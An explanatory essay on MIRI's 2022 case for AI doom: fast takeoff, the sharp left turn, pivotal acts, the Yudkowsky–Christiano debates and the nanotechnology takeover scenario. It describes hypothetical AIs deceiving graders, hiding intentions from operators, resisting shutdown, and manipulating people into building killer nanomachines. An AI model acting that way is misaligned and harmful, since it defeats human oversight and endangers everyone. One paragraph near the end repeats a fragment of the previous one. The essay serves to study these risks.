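# MIRI's 2022 case that a superintelligence would quickly overpower humanity and that a pivotal act was needed

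## What MIRI published in 2022 and what it took for granted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American nonprofit that studies how artificial intelligence might cause human extinction and how to prevent it. In 2022 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its executive director, Nate Soares, published several essays on why they expected the worst. They thought that somebody would fairly soon build an AI far more capable than humanity, and that by default it would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. In the way out they described, the first group with a controllable AI of that kind would use it to take a single action large enough to stop everyone else from building an uncontrollable one. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act.

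Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is far better than human institutions and the best individual humans at nearly all of that work. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A fast takeoff takes days to months, while a gradual one takes years and passes through visible stages. Alignment usually means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, though Yudkowsky asked for much less than that in 2022.

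### Where MIRI stood by the end of 2020

Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into the question, decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem. MIRI recounted this change of aim in its January 2024 strategy update. It was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and, according to the wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, took its present name after its 2012 conference. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about risks from AI. It moved on to theoretical alignment research in 2013, and in 2017 it began a new, more engineering-heavy research push, most of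 which it kept unpublished.

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI had been looking for new foundations for AI that would let people build an alignable system without gradient descent (the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its error). Soares did not know whether MIRI had executed the project badly, the domain was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, but he said the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left.

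The gloom in the 2022 essays predates the collapse of MIRI's own project, though the collapse probably contributed to it. In 2014, Soares put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at about 5 percent; his estimate later rose into double digits for a while and then fell again. In its 2020 update, MIRI was already pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals others had put forward. The failure of its own project left it without a plan to offer instead, so it spent 2021 and 2022 partly looking for a new one, and partly arguing with other researchers and writing down what it believed.

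### From the chat logs to the July posts

Before MIRI set out its case in 2022, Yudkowsky held a series of long text conversations with people who disagreed with him, on the chat service Discord, between September and November 2021. He talked chiefly with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Soares moderated the first exchange, between Ngo and Yudkowsky. MIRI published the logs nearly unedited. The last came out on 28 February 2022, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced it the next day.

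Two disagreements recurred in the conversations. Ngo expected fairly narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research, and he was hopeful about training systems on bounded tasks with human feedback. Yudkowsky replied that any AI strong enough to be decisive would have to search through possible futures for the ones that scored highest, which would make it very dangerous unless somebody had solved alignment. His dispute with Christiano and Cotra was over pace. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, Christiano argued that the world essentially had the technology already, in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and would scale it up steadily over the coming decades with gradual and fairly predictable effects. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would take people by surprise and very quickly become able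 to save or destroy the world. Neither side persuaded the other, and most of the later quarrel over pivotal acts stems from this dispute.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Because of the date, quite a few readers could not tell whether he was serious. He was joking only in the title, since dying with dignity is hardly an organizational strategy, and in the answer to the sixth question, where he half pretends that the rest is an April Fools' prank. He and Soares both later endorsed this account of the post. Bensinger (2022), in MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter*, called the body of the post "entirely non-joking", but MIRI had not decided to give up.

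*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from a reader who disliked the post, summarizes its recommendation in three claims. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. The second is that the right response is to maximize the log odds of survival, and the third is that the way to do so is to think of one's work as helping humanity die with more dignity. If the chance of survival is p, the log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Going from a 1 percent chance to a 2 percent chance roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 50 percent to 67 percent, so the two improvements count about the same on this scale. A person who believes the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore still do work that counts, without pretending that the chances are good. The reply accepted the first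 two claims but objected to the third, because its author found the mindset depressing and expected to work worse under it.

In June, Yudkowsky gave the reasons for this pessimism in MIRI's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), the list at the center of the debate. Soares had added two posts by mid-July. In one, he described the "sharp left turn," his name for the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalize widely while its alignment does not. In the other, published on 12 July, he went through several current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting this problem.

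In his newsletter at the end of July, Bensinger presented the list and the first of these posts as major publications, and linked to responses by Christiano and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He also clarified that MIRI's leaders wanted humanity to build AGI eventually, because they thought that never building it would lose nearly all of the future's value.

### The list and its bar for success

Yudkowsky opens by saying that he had failed several times to write a well-organized version and was publishing a bad one rather than nothing. The result is more orderly than he suggests. Three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1, set out what he assumes and what he is claiming. Another 43 numbered points follow in three sections, the second of which has four parts.

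| Section | Points | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–9 | Why the problem is lethal, has a deadline, and does not go away if one builds only weak AI |
| B.1 | 10–15 | Carrying alignment over from safe training to dangerous use |
| B.2 | 16–24 | Getting an AI to have a chosen goal in the first place |
| B.3 | 25–33 | Finding out what an AI is thinking, and checking its output |
| B.4 | 34–36 | Other schemes, such as setting AIs against each other or keeping one locked in |
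| C | 37–43 | Why the existing field of AI safety is not solving any of this |

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would settle for a powerful AGI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a mathematical proof of safety or for an AI that fully shares human values. If there are any survivors, he says, the makers have solved alignment. He thinks nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting below near-certain extinction, and that a team that managed this could probably get the risk under 5 percent with only slightly more effort. Soares adopts the same threshold in a footnote and calls the pursuit of provable guarantees silly.

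This low standard for safety answers the common complaint that MIRI demands perfection and then despairs of getting it. It also makes MIRI's claim bolder, since a critic need only show a decent chance that somebody survives. But the standard also requires an AI that can perform a superhuman feat that changes the world's situation, which no number of well-behaved chatbots would meet. Much of the later argument over whether the evidence has gone against Yudkowsky depends on whether people have the safety requirement or the capability requirement in mind.

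Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claims that nobody has those methods now or is on course to find them in time.

### What the list assumes

Yudkowsky tells readers who do not already accept two ideas, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, to find a different introduction. Without these ideas, there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to be hostile.

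Orthogonality is the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The stock example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. It could understand human morality better than people do and still keep making paperclips. MIRI's founders had denied this in 2000.

The thesis, though, is only about what is possible. It leaves open what goals an AI will have after people have trained it on human writing and rewarded it for being helpful, so one could accept it and still be fairly relaxed. The list's argument depends on a stronger claim about how training works, which Soares states most clearly. He argues that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so improving minds tend to converge on good reasoning. But he says a mind's goals are a free parameter, and nothing comparable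 pulls them toward what people want. Much of Section B defends this claim, which is much easier to dispute than the paperclip example.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Yudkowsky's example is a robot whose only goal is to bring somebody coffee. Even if it doesn't fear death, it has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't bring the coffee if it is switched off. For similar reasons, it has some use for money and computing power, and it would do well to stop people from changing its goal. Here too, the thesis leaves open how strong these reasons are. A robot that would lose a fight with its owners does better to cooperate, or at least to look cooperative, but one that can expect to win has a reason to kill them.

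A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition in the world combined. The advantage depends on the gap between one AI and everything that might resist it, including other AIs, which is why the speed of takeoff matters so much to MIRI's case. An AI that went from mediocre to vastly superhuman in a week would very likely have such an advantage, while a brilliant AI only six months ahead of a dozen rivals may not. The term describes what an unaligned AI would have over humanity, and a pivotal act is roughly what the makers of an aligned AI would do with the same kind of lead.

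Little of this was new in 2022. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky spent much of the 2000s developing the idea. His 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories and persuades an unwitting human to mix the products, the same scenario the list uses. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the picture most systematically, with both theses, an analysis of takeoff speeds, and a chapter on whether the leading project could get a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky in 2022 hedged much less than Bostrom, who had qualified nearly every claim, and he applied the argument directly to deep learning, the method behind systems like GPT-3. Deep learning was only beginning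 to gain prominence when Bostrom was writing.

### The argument in outline

These are the views of individuals, and the two main authors, Soares and Yudkowsky, describe the difficulty differently. Soares flatly denies that he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult as a technical matter. He thinks it is a fairly normal scientific problem and despairs because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard part. Yudkowsky's list gives the impression that no approach will work. MIRI published both, and its leaders largely shared the conclusion. Views among the research staff varied more. When a colleague polled them in 2021, only five answered, and they put the chance of things going badly wrong at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

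MIRI's 2024 update describes the organization as people who share a "loose set of intuitions", and when it sums up the main points of the 2021–2022 writings it keeps to broad ones: smarter-than-human AI may come soon, the world is not ready, technical understanding falls far short of what the task requires, and neither giving up nor wishful thinking will help. Nanotechnology and pivotal acts are not on that list of main points. (By then MIRI had also shifted its main effort to policy.)

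So the detailed argument is mostly Yudkowsky's, though Soares supplied part of it. Yudkowsky never set it out as a chain of steps, but the parts about power fit together as one. The chain has no step about why the AI would want to win, because the two theses and Section B are meant to cover that.

1. An AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, too quickly for governments or rival developers to react.
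2. It then has the means of victory. Starting from little more than an internet connection, it can get hold of technology that frees it from dependence on people and lets it kill all of them at once. Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology. Together with the first link, this gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
3. People cannot foresee its strategy. It considers options that never occur to them, so they can neither block its plan in advance nor safely check a plan that it hands them. If nanotechnology turns out to be a bad example, this link has to carry more of the weight.
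4. There is no second try. The first time anyone runs such an AI with the wrong goals, it kills the people who would have corrected the error, and practice on weaker systems does not prepare them well enough.
5. A pivotal act is therefore necessary. One careful team's success buys little time, because Yudkowsky expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. The team has to use its AI to stop them all, and an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak for that.

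## Why MIRI expected AI to pass human level quickly

People who argue about takeoff often conflate three claims. The first is that AI will end up far more capable than humans. The second is that it will get there from roughly human level within months or a few years. The third and boldest is that it will do so discontinuously, so that no slightly weaker predecessor could already do nearly as much as the AI that far surpasses humans. Yudkowsky holds all three. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to the list, Christiano rejects the discontinuity but expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" and sees no strong technical hurdle right around human level. He also thinks the world will probably go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognizable in years rather than decades, with a real chance of months.

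Yudkowsky's grounds differ a lot in strength, and a couple of them bear only on whether AI will exceed humans, which Christiano already grants.

### Go without human games

Point 1 of MIRI's list uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 and that learned the board game Go from the rules alone, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky writes that it passed everything people had learned about Go after a day or so. Given a position, AlphaZero's neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure used these suggestions to look ahead and usually found better moves. Training then adjusted the network to imitate the search and to predict the actual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and this cycle repeated over millions of games that the program played against itself.

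Yudkowsky was answering people who expected AI to reach human level by learning from humans and then struggle to improve because no one could teach it more. AlphaZero is a good answer to them. It learned from its own search, so its training worked the same way after it reached the level of the best human player.

Go is weaker evidence about speed. A Go program can play a whole game in seconds on a perfect simulator, and the rules determine who won. An AI that has to improve at designing drugs or running a company has no such simulator and must often wait for real-world results. Someone might find a way around this. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says that much better general training data, of the kind self-play provides in games, is a wildcard that could turn steady, predictable progress into a jump to superintelligence.

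Christiano also doubts that Go was much of a jump. Individual programmers had written most of the best earlier programs before a large laboratory took an interest. In his September 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he estimated the resulting leap at roughly a few years of ordinary progress and proposed checking this by plotting playing strength against research spending, though he admitted he did not know the history in much detail. When the two resumed with Cotra on 20 September, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and asked him whether neural networks would make a noticeable bump in a graph of chess programs' strength over time. Christiano expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on the technology by the time anyone is close to AGI, so nobody could leap ahead just by being the first to spend heavily.

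### How far a bit of evidence goes

Yudkowsky adds that a mind much smarter than a human could learn from much less evidence. He thinks the theoretical limits on how much a mind can learn from a given amount of evidence are very high. One limit he gives is that each bit of information the mind could not already fully predict can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the hypotheses it is considering.

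Suppose somebody has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If half of them imply that the answer to some question is yes and the other half imply no, the answer rules out half of them. Ten questions that each halve the remaining hypotheses leave 1,024, and twenty leave one. So 20 well-chosen bits can single out one possibility in about a million.

Badly chosen questions do far worse. If one asks "Is it hypothesis number 7?", the answer will almost certainly be no, and 1,048,575 candidates remain. (A lucky yes would eliminate all the others at once, so the limit strictly applies to the average. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit on average, and only if both answers are equally likely. The question about number 7 gives about 0.00002 bits.)

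The limit on how much can be learned from data is still far above what human scientists achieve, so a better reasoner could learn more from the same data. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long can take 4¹⁰⁰ forms, or 2²⁰⁰, so 200 yes-or-no answers could identify any one of them if each answer ruled out half the remaining possibilities. An ordinary photograph holds millions of bits, though most of them are predictable or irrelevant.

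The maximum rate of learning leaves room for improvement, but that doesn't show that any machine could achieve much of it. The reasoner must already have the true hypothesis among its candidates, and it must work out what each of the million hypotheses predicts, which may take far more computing than collecting the observation did. Real measurements are noisy, and the test that would rule out half the hypotheses may take a month in a laboratory. Even if a finished superintelligence could learn at close to the maximum rate, we would still know little about how long its developers would need to get from a human-level system to a superintelligence.

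### The simple core and the late human burst

The case for a sudden gain depends more on Yudkowsky's claim, in point 22 of the list, that general intelligence has a relatively simple core. He thinks this core explains why complicated thinking works at all, and that a strong enough optimization process will find it. Such a core would also explain why general intelligence exists, rather than just many unrelated skills.

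Yudkowsky's evidence is the human species. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. Much the same brains later built nuclear power plants, which requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy that their ancestors never needed. Evolution works by adding genes, and not very many of them, so he infers that a modest change to something like a chimpanzee's brain opened up all of these fields together. An AI that came across the same structure would also improve in many fields together. Unlike evolution, its developers could then add a hundred times as many chips to get a brain a hundred times as large, and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast.

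In point 15, Yudkowsky describes a takeoff of early modern humans that lasted about 50,000 years. Farming began only after some 40,000 years, and nearly all technology appeared in the last 10,000. That is about 500 generations, which is hardly any time for natural selection to respond, and in that time people acquired contraception and much else that did not exist when their instincts evolved. Soares makes the related argument that a plot of the top airspeed, altitude or cargo capacity of any animal over time would bend sharply upward when one species began to use machines.

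Christiano had answered the comparison with chimpanzees in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which Yudkowsky went through passage by passage in 2021. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless as engineers because evolution was not optimizing for usefulness. A trait can change abruptly when nothing is optimizing it, but it usually changes more smoothly under steady optimization. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so Christiano expected that if generality is useful, they would trade other things away to get some of it as early as possible, and the first general systems would be weak.

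Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano pointed out that evolution and AI training differ, then returned to smooth progress as the default without showing that the difference produces smoothness. Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent may be different, since GPT-3 already had an odd, shallow breadth that no animal ever had. He insisted only that a deeper kind of generality also exists, and that somebody may find it before the shallow kind has time to transform the economy.

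Humans do show that an easy route to very broad abilities exists. But we can't tell from this one example how likely gradient descent is to take that route before it produces a long series of broad but shallower systems. Gradient descent has arguably produced such a series since 2022, with language models.

### Whether culture explains the burst

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope attacked the analogy most directly. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) offers a different explanation of the burst in human capabilities, one that does not require a sudden improvement in human brains.

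Pope argues that animals already learned quickly within their lifetimes, but in most species what each animal learned died with it, and only genes passed to the next generation. In his account, humans were the first to pass on a significant part of what they learned. He supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives through culture, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

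AI developers have no comparable waste to recover, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the design. They do start each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last one, so reusing all the old computing would help far less than culture helped humans. Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the pace of AI, even as an illustration.

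That conclusion goes too far. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because the old case usually has some mechanism that the new one lacks. But Pope could drop this absolute standard and keep his explanation of the burst.

One difficulty with Pope's explanation is that young chimpanzees learn to use tools from their elders, so other animals do not lose everything when a generation dies. Humans must then differ in how much their culture could build on itself, and a fairly small change in the brain may have made that possible, which would bring Pope's account rather close to Yudkowsky's. Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on Pope's post, is that farming societies pulled far ahead of other human groups that already had culture and the same kind of brain. Pope could reply that dense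 populations and writing preserved more learning, but that would suggest that removing a bottleneck can happen more than once. Today's language models mostly keep nothing in their networks from one conversation to the next, and it is at least an open question whether fixing that would produce a similar but smaller jump in ability.

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, had made an earlier version of the culture argument. He thought that humans had made a one-time gain by learning to accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky again answered with Go, where a program played better without the knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries. That is a fair reply to the claim that human culture will hold AI back, but it doesn't make the sudden rise in human ability a better guide to how suddenly AI will improve.

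Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, and he describes two ways it could happen. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of humans. Or an AI could gather its own training data, for instance by running biological experiments in quick succession and learning from each result. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the burst in human capabilities, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many times faster than everything before it. He also expects narrower gains, since competence in a new field usually requires data from that field. If he is right, AI may still go from human level to far beyond it in a few years, but MIRI loses its main historical example of a discontinuity.

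### The sharp left turn

MIRI's leaders worried about a burst of AI ability mainly because they expected alignment to fail during it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games and simulations to pursue goals its operators describe in English. The AI lets certain characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine the Minecraft world and gives good answers to moral questions, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it more or less threatens the world by itself, although nobody trained it for its most dangerous feats. It still avoids fooling itself about bad news, as it was trained to, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

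Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry in point 21 of the list. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but a wrong goal may not produce any errors. For example, an AI that tries to tell the truth and one that tries to say whatever its graders will approve score the same wherever the graders can check the answers. Training therefore doesn't favor the truthful one, and the two answer differently only on questions that the graders cannot check. Soares's claim that a mind's goals are a free parameter rests on the same asymmetry. He also thinks that gains in capability weaken alignment directly. A more capable AI understands better that being shut down would interfere with its goal, so its trained habit of accepting shutdown comes under more pressure. The analogy is again to humans, who evolved a desire for sex because it led to children, then invented condoms when they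 became clever enough to understand the connection.

Soares expects an AI whose intelligence is general enough to be dangerous to overtake humans without needing to rewrite itself, much as humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. The core idea of the sharp left turn does not depend on speed. The definition on the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* wiki page does not mention it, and the failure could in principle take years. A sudden turn is worse because nobody has time to notice the failure and retrain the AI.

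Christiano agrees that training gives an AI a good model of the world more robustly than it gives it a habit of being nice. But he doesn't think any foreseeable method of building AI would require alignment to survive one huge leap from low to high intelligence. He expects developers to keep training the AI as it gradually improves, so each round of correction has to hold only until the next.

Christiano therefore prefers animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy. A breeder watches the animals and chooses which ones reproduce, whereas nothing intervened when people started using contraception. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he guesses that it would break down only at a level very far beyond current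 human abilities. One commenter who agreed with almost everything else in his post was pretty uncertain what such a program would produce. A breeder can select only for behavior he can observe, so an animal clever enough to act friendly while he is watching would also pass. Still, breeding is closer than natural selection to what AI companies do, and it supports a much more tentative conclusion than the one Yudkowsky draws from evolution.

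Pope listed eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. He expected none of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically, though he made an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure. He also suggested picking pairs at random and measuring the interference. The experiment is sensible, but most of the advances on his list are ordinary engineering improvements, and Soares already expects alignment to look fine under that sort of progress. He predicts that AIs will improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and says he will not count this against his view.

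This leaves little that could count against the theory. Soares calls the situation inconvenient. A real technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a left turn, but he cannot say beforehand which thresholds. An outsider has no good way to tell whether the theory is failing or the left turn just hasn't happened yet. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reviews the dispute and also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI will act on its own and how much people will supervise it, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

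### Smooth progress and sudden effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021 whether AI progress would be discontinuous. Christiano had proposed calling a takeoff gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, so even a gradual takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds."

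Part of the reason was regulation. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. He expected AI to run into similar obstacles in housing, medicine and transport until it was powerful enough to ignore them. But in that case AI could improve fairly steadily while regulation limited its use, so a flat economy followed by a catastrophe would not show that AI had improved in a jump.

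Yudkowsky made a separate argument about self-improvement in reply to Christiano, who had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the reaction in a nuclear pile, which depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and the factor is 0.999, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 billion. A small, continuous increase in the factor can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. An AI's improvements to itself could multiply in the same way if each one leads on average to slightly more than one further improvement.

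Christiano replies that human researchers are already improving AI at a good pace, and that AI will add to their work before it replaces it. If humans contribute x and AI contributes y, total progress is x + y. At first y is too small to notice. As y catches up with x, total progress speeds up, but from roughly the rate humans had already reached. Christiano therefore guessed that the first doubling in AI's impact after that point would take about a year rather than a few weeks, and he saw no reason for AI to overtake human researchers at a speed vastly greater than theirs. In his 2022 reply he argued more generally that AI will improve AI by doing research and development much as people do, getting gradually better at it, and that "smart enough to improve itself" is not a crucial threshold.

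On Christiano's own figures, AI might double the pace of research after a year, double it again six months later and again three months after that. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. The pattern would break before then, but even a continuous takeoff can leave governments very little time.

Smooth progress in ability can also have sudden effects. Yudkowsky compared an AI that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean from its operators with one that can hide everything. The weaker AI has good reason to behave, because the operators would catch it, while the stronger one can attack. The two AIs may be only hours apart in development. Christiano similarly thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for people to resist.

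He rejected the idea that the AI behind the coup could appear without weaker predecessors. If some system can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, then years earlier there was one that could do it in a month, and that one would have reached superintelligence first. This assumes that many people are working hard on the relevant technology, leaving no large, easy gain for a newcomer to find.

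Christiano and Yudkowsky then argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought that, if the result held up, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that an earlier DeepMind program, MuZero, would have needed about four times as many frames to play as well. Christiano found a fourfold gain only mildly surprising, because few people had worked on learning Atari from so little play, MuZero had not held the record at it, and combining two existing methods would already have beaten the record by a good margin.

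Christiano agreed that his view depends on transformative AI coming from a crowded, well-funded line of research. Large applications from clever insights in neglected fields would count seriously against him. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed a test, Christiano replied that the present world was too unlike the conditions he had in mind. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky predicted wild events at the end and nothing unusual beforehand, yet claimed past surprises as support. Both complaints seem fair, and they help explain why the two had such trouble finding anything to bet on. They did eventually state odds on how soon an AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

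 and they help explain why the two had such trouble finding anything to bet on, although they did eventually state odds on how soon an AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Yudkowsky usually responded to the gradual scenarios by saying that everyone still dies. But it matters a good deal to MIRI's argument whether other AIs are nearly as capable as the leading one. Christiano expected that by the time any AI could decisively overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research and development. An AI in that world would face much stronger opposition than the one in Yudkowsky's scenario.

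## Nanotechnology and synthetic biology as the assumed route to victory

An AI that has overtaken everybody else still runs on computers that people own, power and repair. If it killed all those people on its first day, the electricity would soon fail and the AI would stop too. Yudkowsky addresses this problem in point 2 of his list. He claims that a mind with enough cognitive power and any reasonably wide channel for influencing the world "will not find it difficult" to reach overpowering abilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. An ordinary internet connection would be wide enough.

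Independence from people matters as much as the ability to overpower them. An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive, whatever its other goals, but it loses that reason once it can get energy and build things by itself.

Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules. In his scenario, the AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix what the companies send back. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds better machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies, and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls them "diamondoid bacteria", although they would be machines rather than living things.

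For this to work, the machines must be physically possible, and the AI must be able to design them with few experiments, get them made without anyone noticing, and finish before rivals or governments catch up.

### What refuting the example would prove

Yudkowsky offers the scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Since a human thought of this plan, a much better planner should find one that works at least as well, quite possibly one no human would think of. Showing that this plan would fail therefore doesn't show that the AI would fail.

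Yudkowsky relies on the nanotechnology example to some extent, since he writes that there has been "pretty detailed analysis" of what nanotechnology could achieve and that this is enough to establish the point. If that analysis is wrong, a superintelligence may still be very powerful, but the example would no longer be evidence for a lower bound on what it could do.

In September 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, an investigation of whether anyone could build such machines. Readers argued in the comments over what a negative answer would show. One of them imagined a woman who repeatedly says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but her listeners should trust the prediction somewhat less.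 Another commenter replied that the real theory was sabotage, and that the boilers were only one answer to people who kept asking how a saboteur could do it. The first side answered that people choose their clearest example, so its failure should lower trust in the prediction at least a little.

How much someone's confidence should fall on learning that nanotechnology doesn't work depends on how much of it came from nanotechnology. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a superintelligence could quickly find some technology that would let it win outright, and thinks that, if any such technology exists, there is a 50 percent chance that nanotechnology is one. Learning that nanotechnology doesn't work should lower her confidence from 80 percent to about 67 percent. If she had put the chance for nanotechnology at 90 percent, her confidence should fall to about 29 percent.

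### Whether the machines are physically possible

Chemists usually make things by mixing molecules in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the word "nanotechnology", proposed building devices that would hold each reactive molecule exactly where it should react. He called such a device a molecular assembler. The technique is called mechanosynthesis.

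Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, is the classic analysis of what this could achieve. He chose designs whose performance he could calculate rather than the best ones he could imagine. For example, his computers consist of moving diamond rods because these were easier to analyze in 1992 than electronics on that scale. Four years later, he and Ralph Merkle estimated that a more advanced design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though their assumptions were less cautious.

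MIRI defends the idea at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its best evidence is that living cells already do much of what the scenario requires. Algae are microscopic factories that run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, are essentially the same as those in porcupines and fruit flies. So tiny self-copying machines are possible, and the dispute is over whether an engineer could build ones that far outdo cells.

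MIRI thinks biology leaves room for improvement because evolution mostly has to work through small changes, each useful by itself. One nerve connecting a giraffe's brain and throat runs about fifteen feet, down the neck, around the aorta and back up, because rerouting it would take several changes at once. Evolution also builds mainly with proteins, whose chains keep their folded shape through forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. MIRI compares these forces to static cling, which is a little misleading, since strong bonds run along the length of each chain. As an example of a better design, MIRI cites an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998 and that nobody knows how to build. It would store oxygen under pressure in a diamond shell and deliver 236 times as much of it per unit of volume as a real cell.

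The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He and Drexler exchanged letters in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that an assembler would position molecules without them, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

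Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could make. The known ones work in water, and biology has never used them to make steel, copper, or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position or the ingredients, or choose another target. Smalley thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

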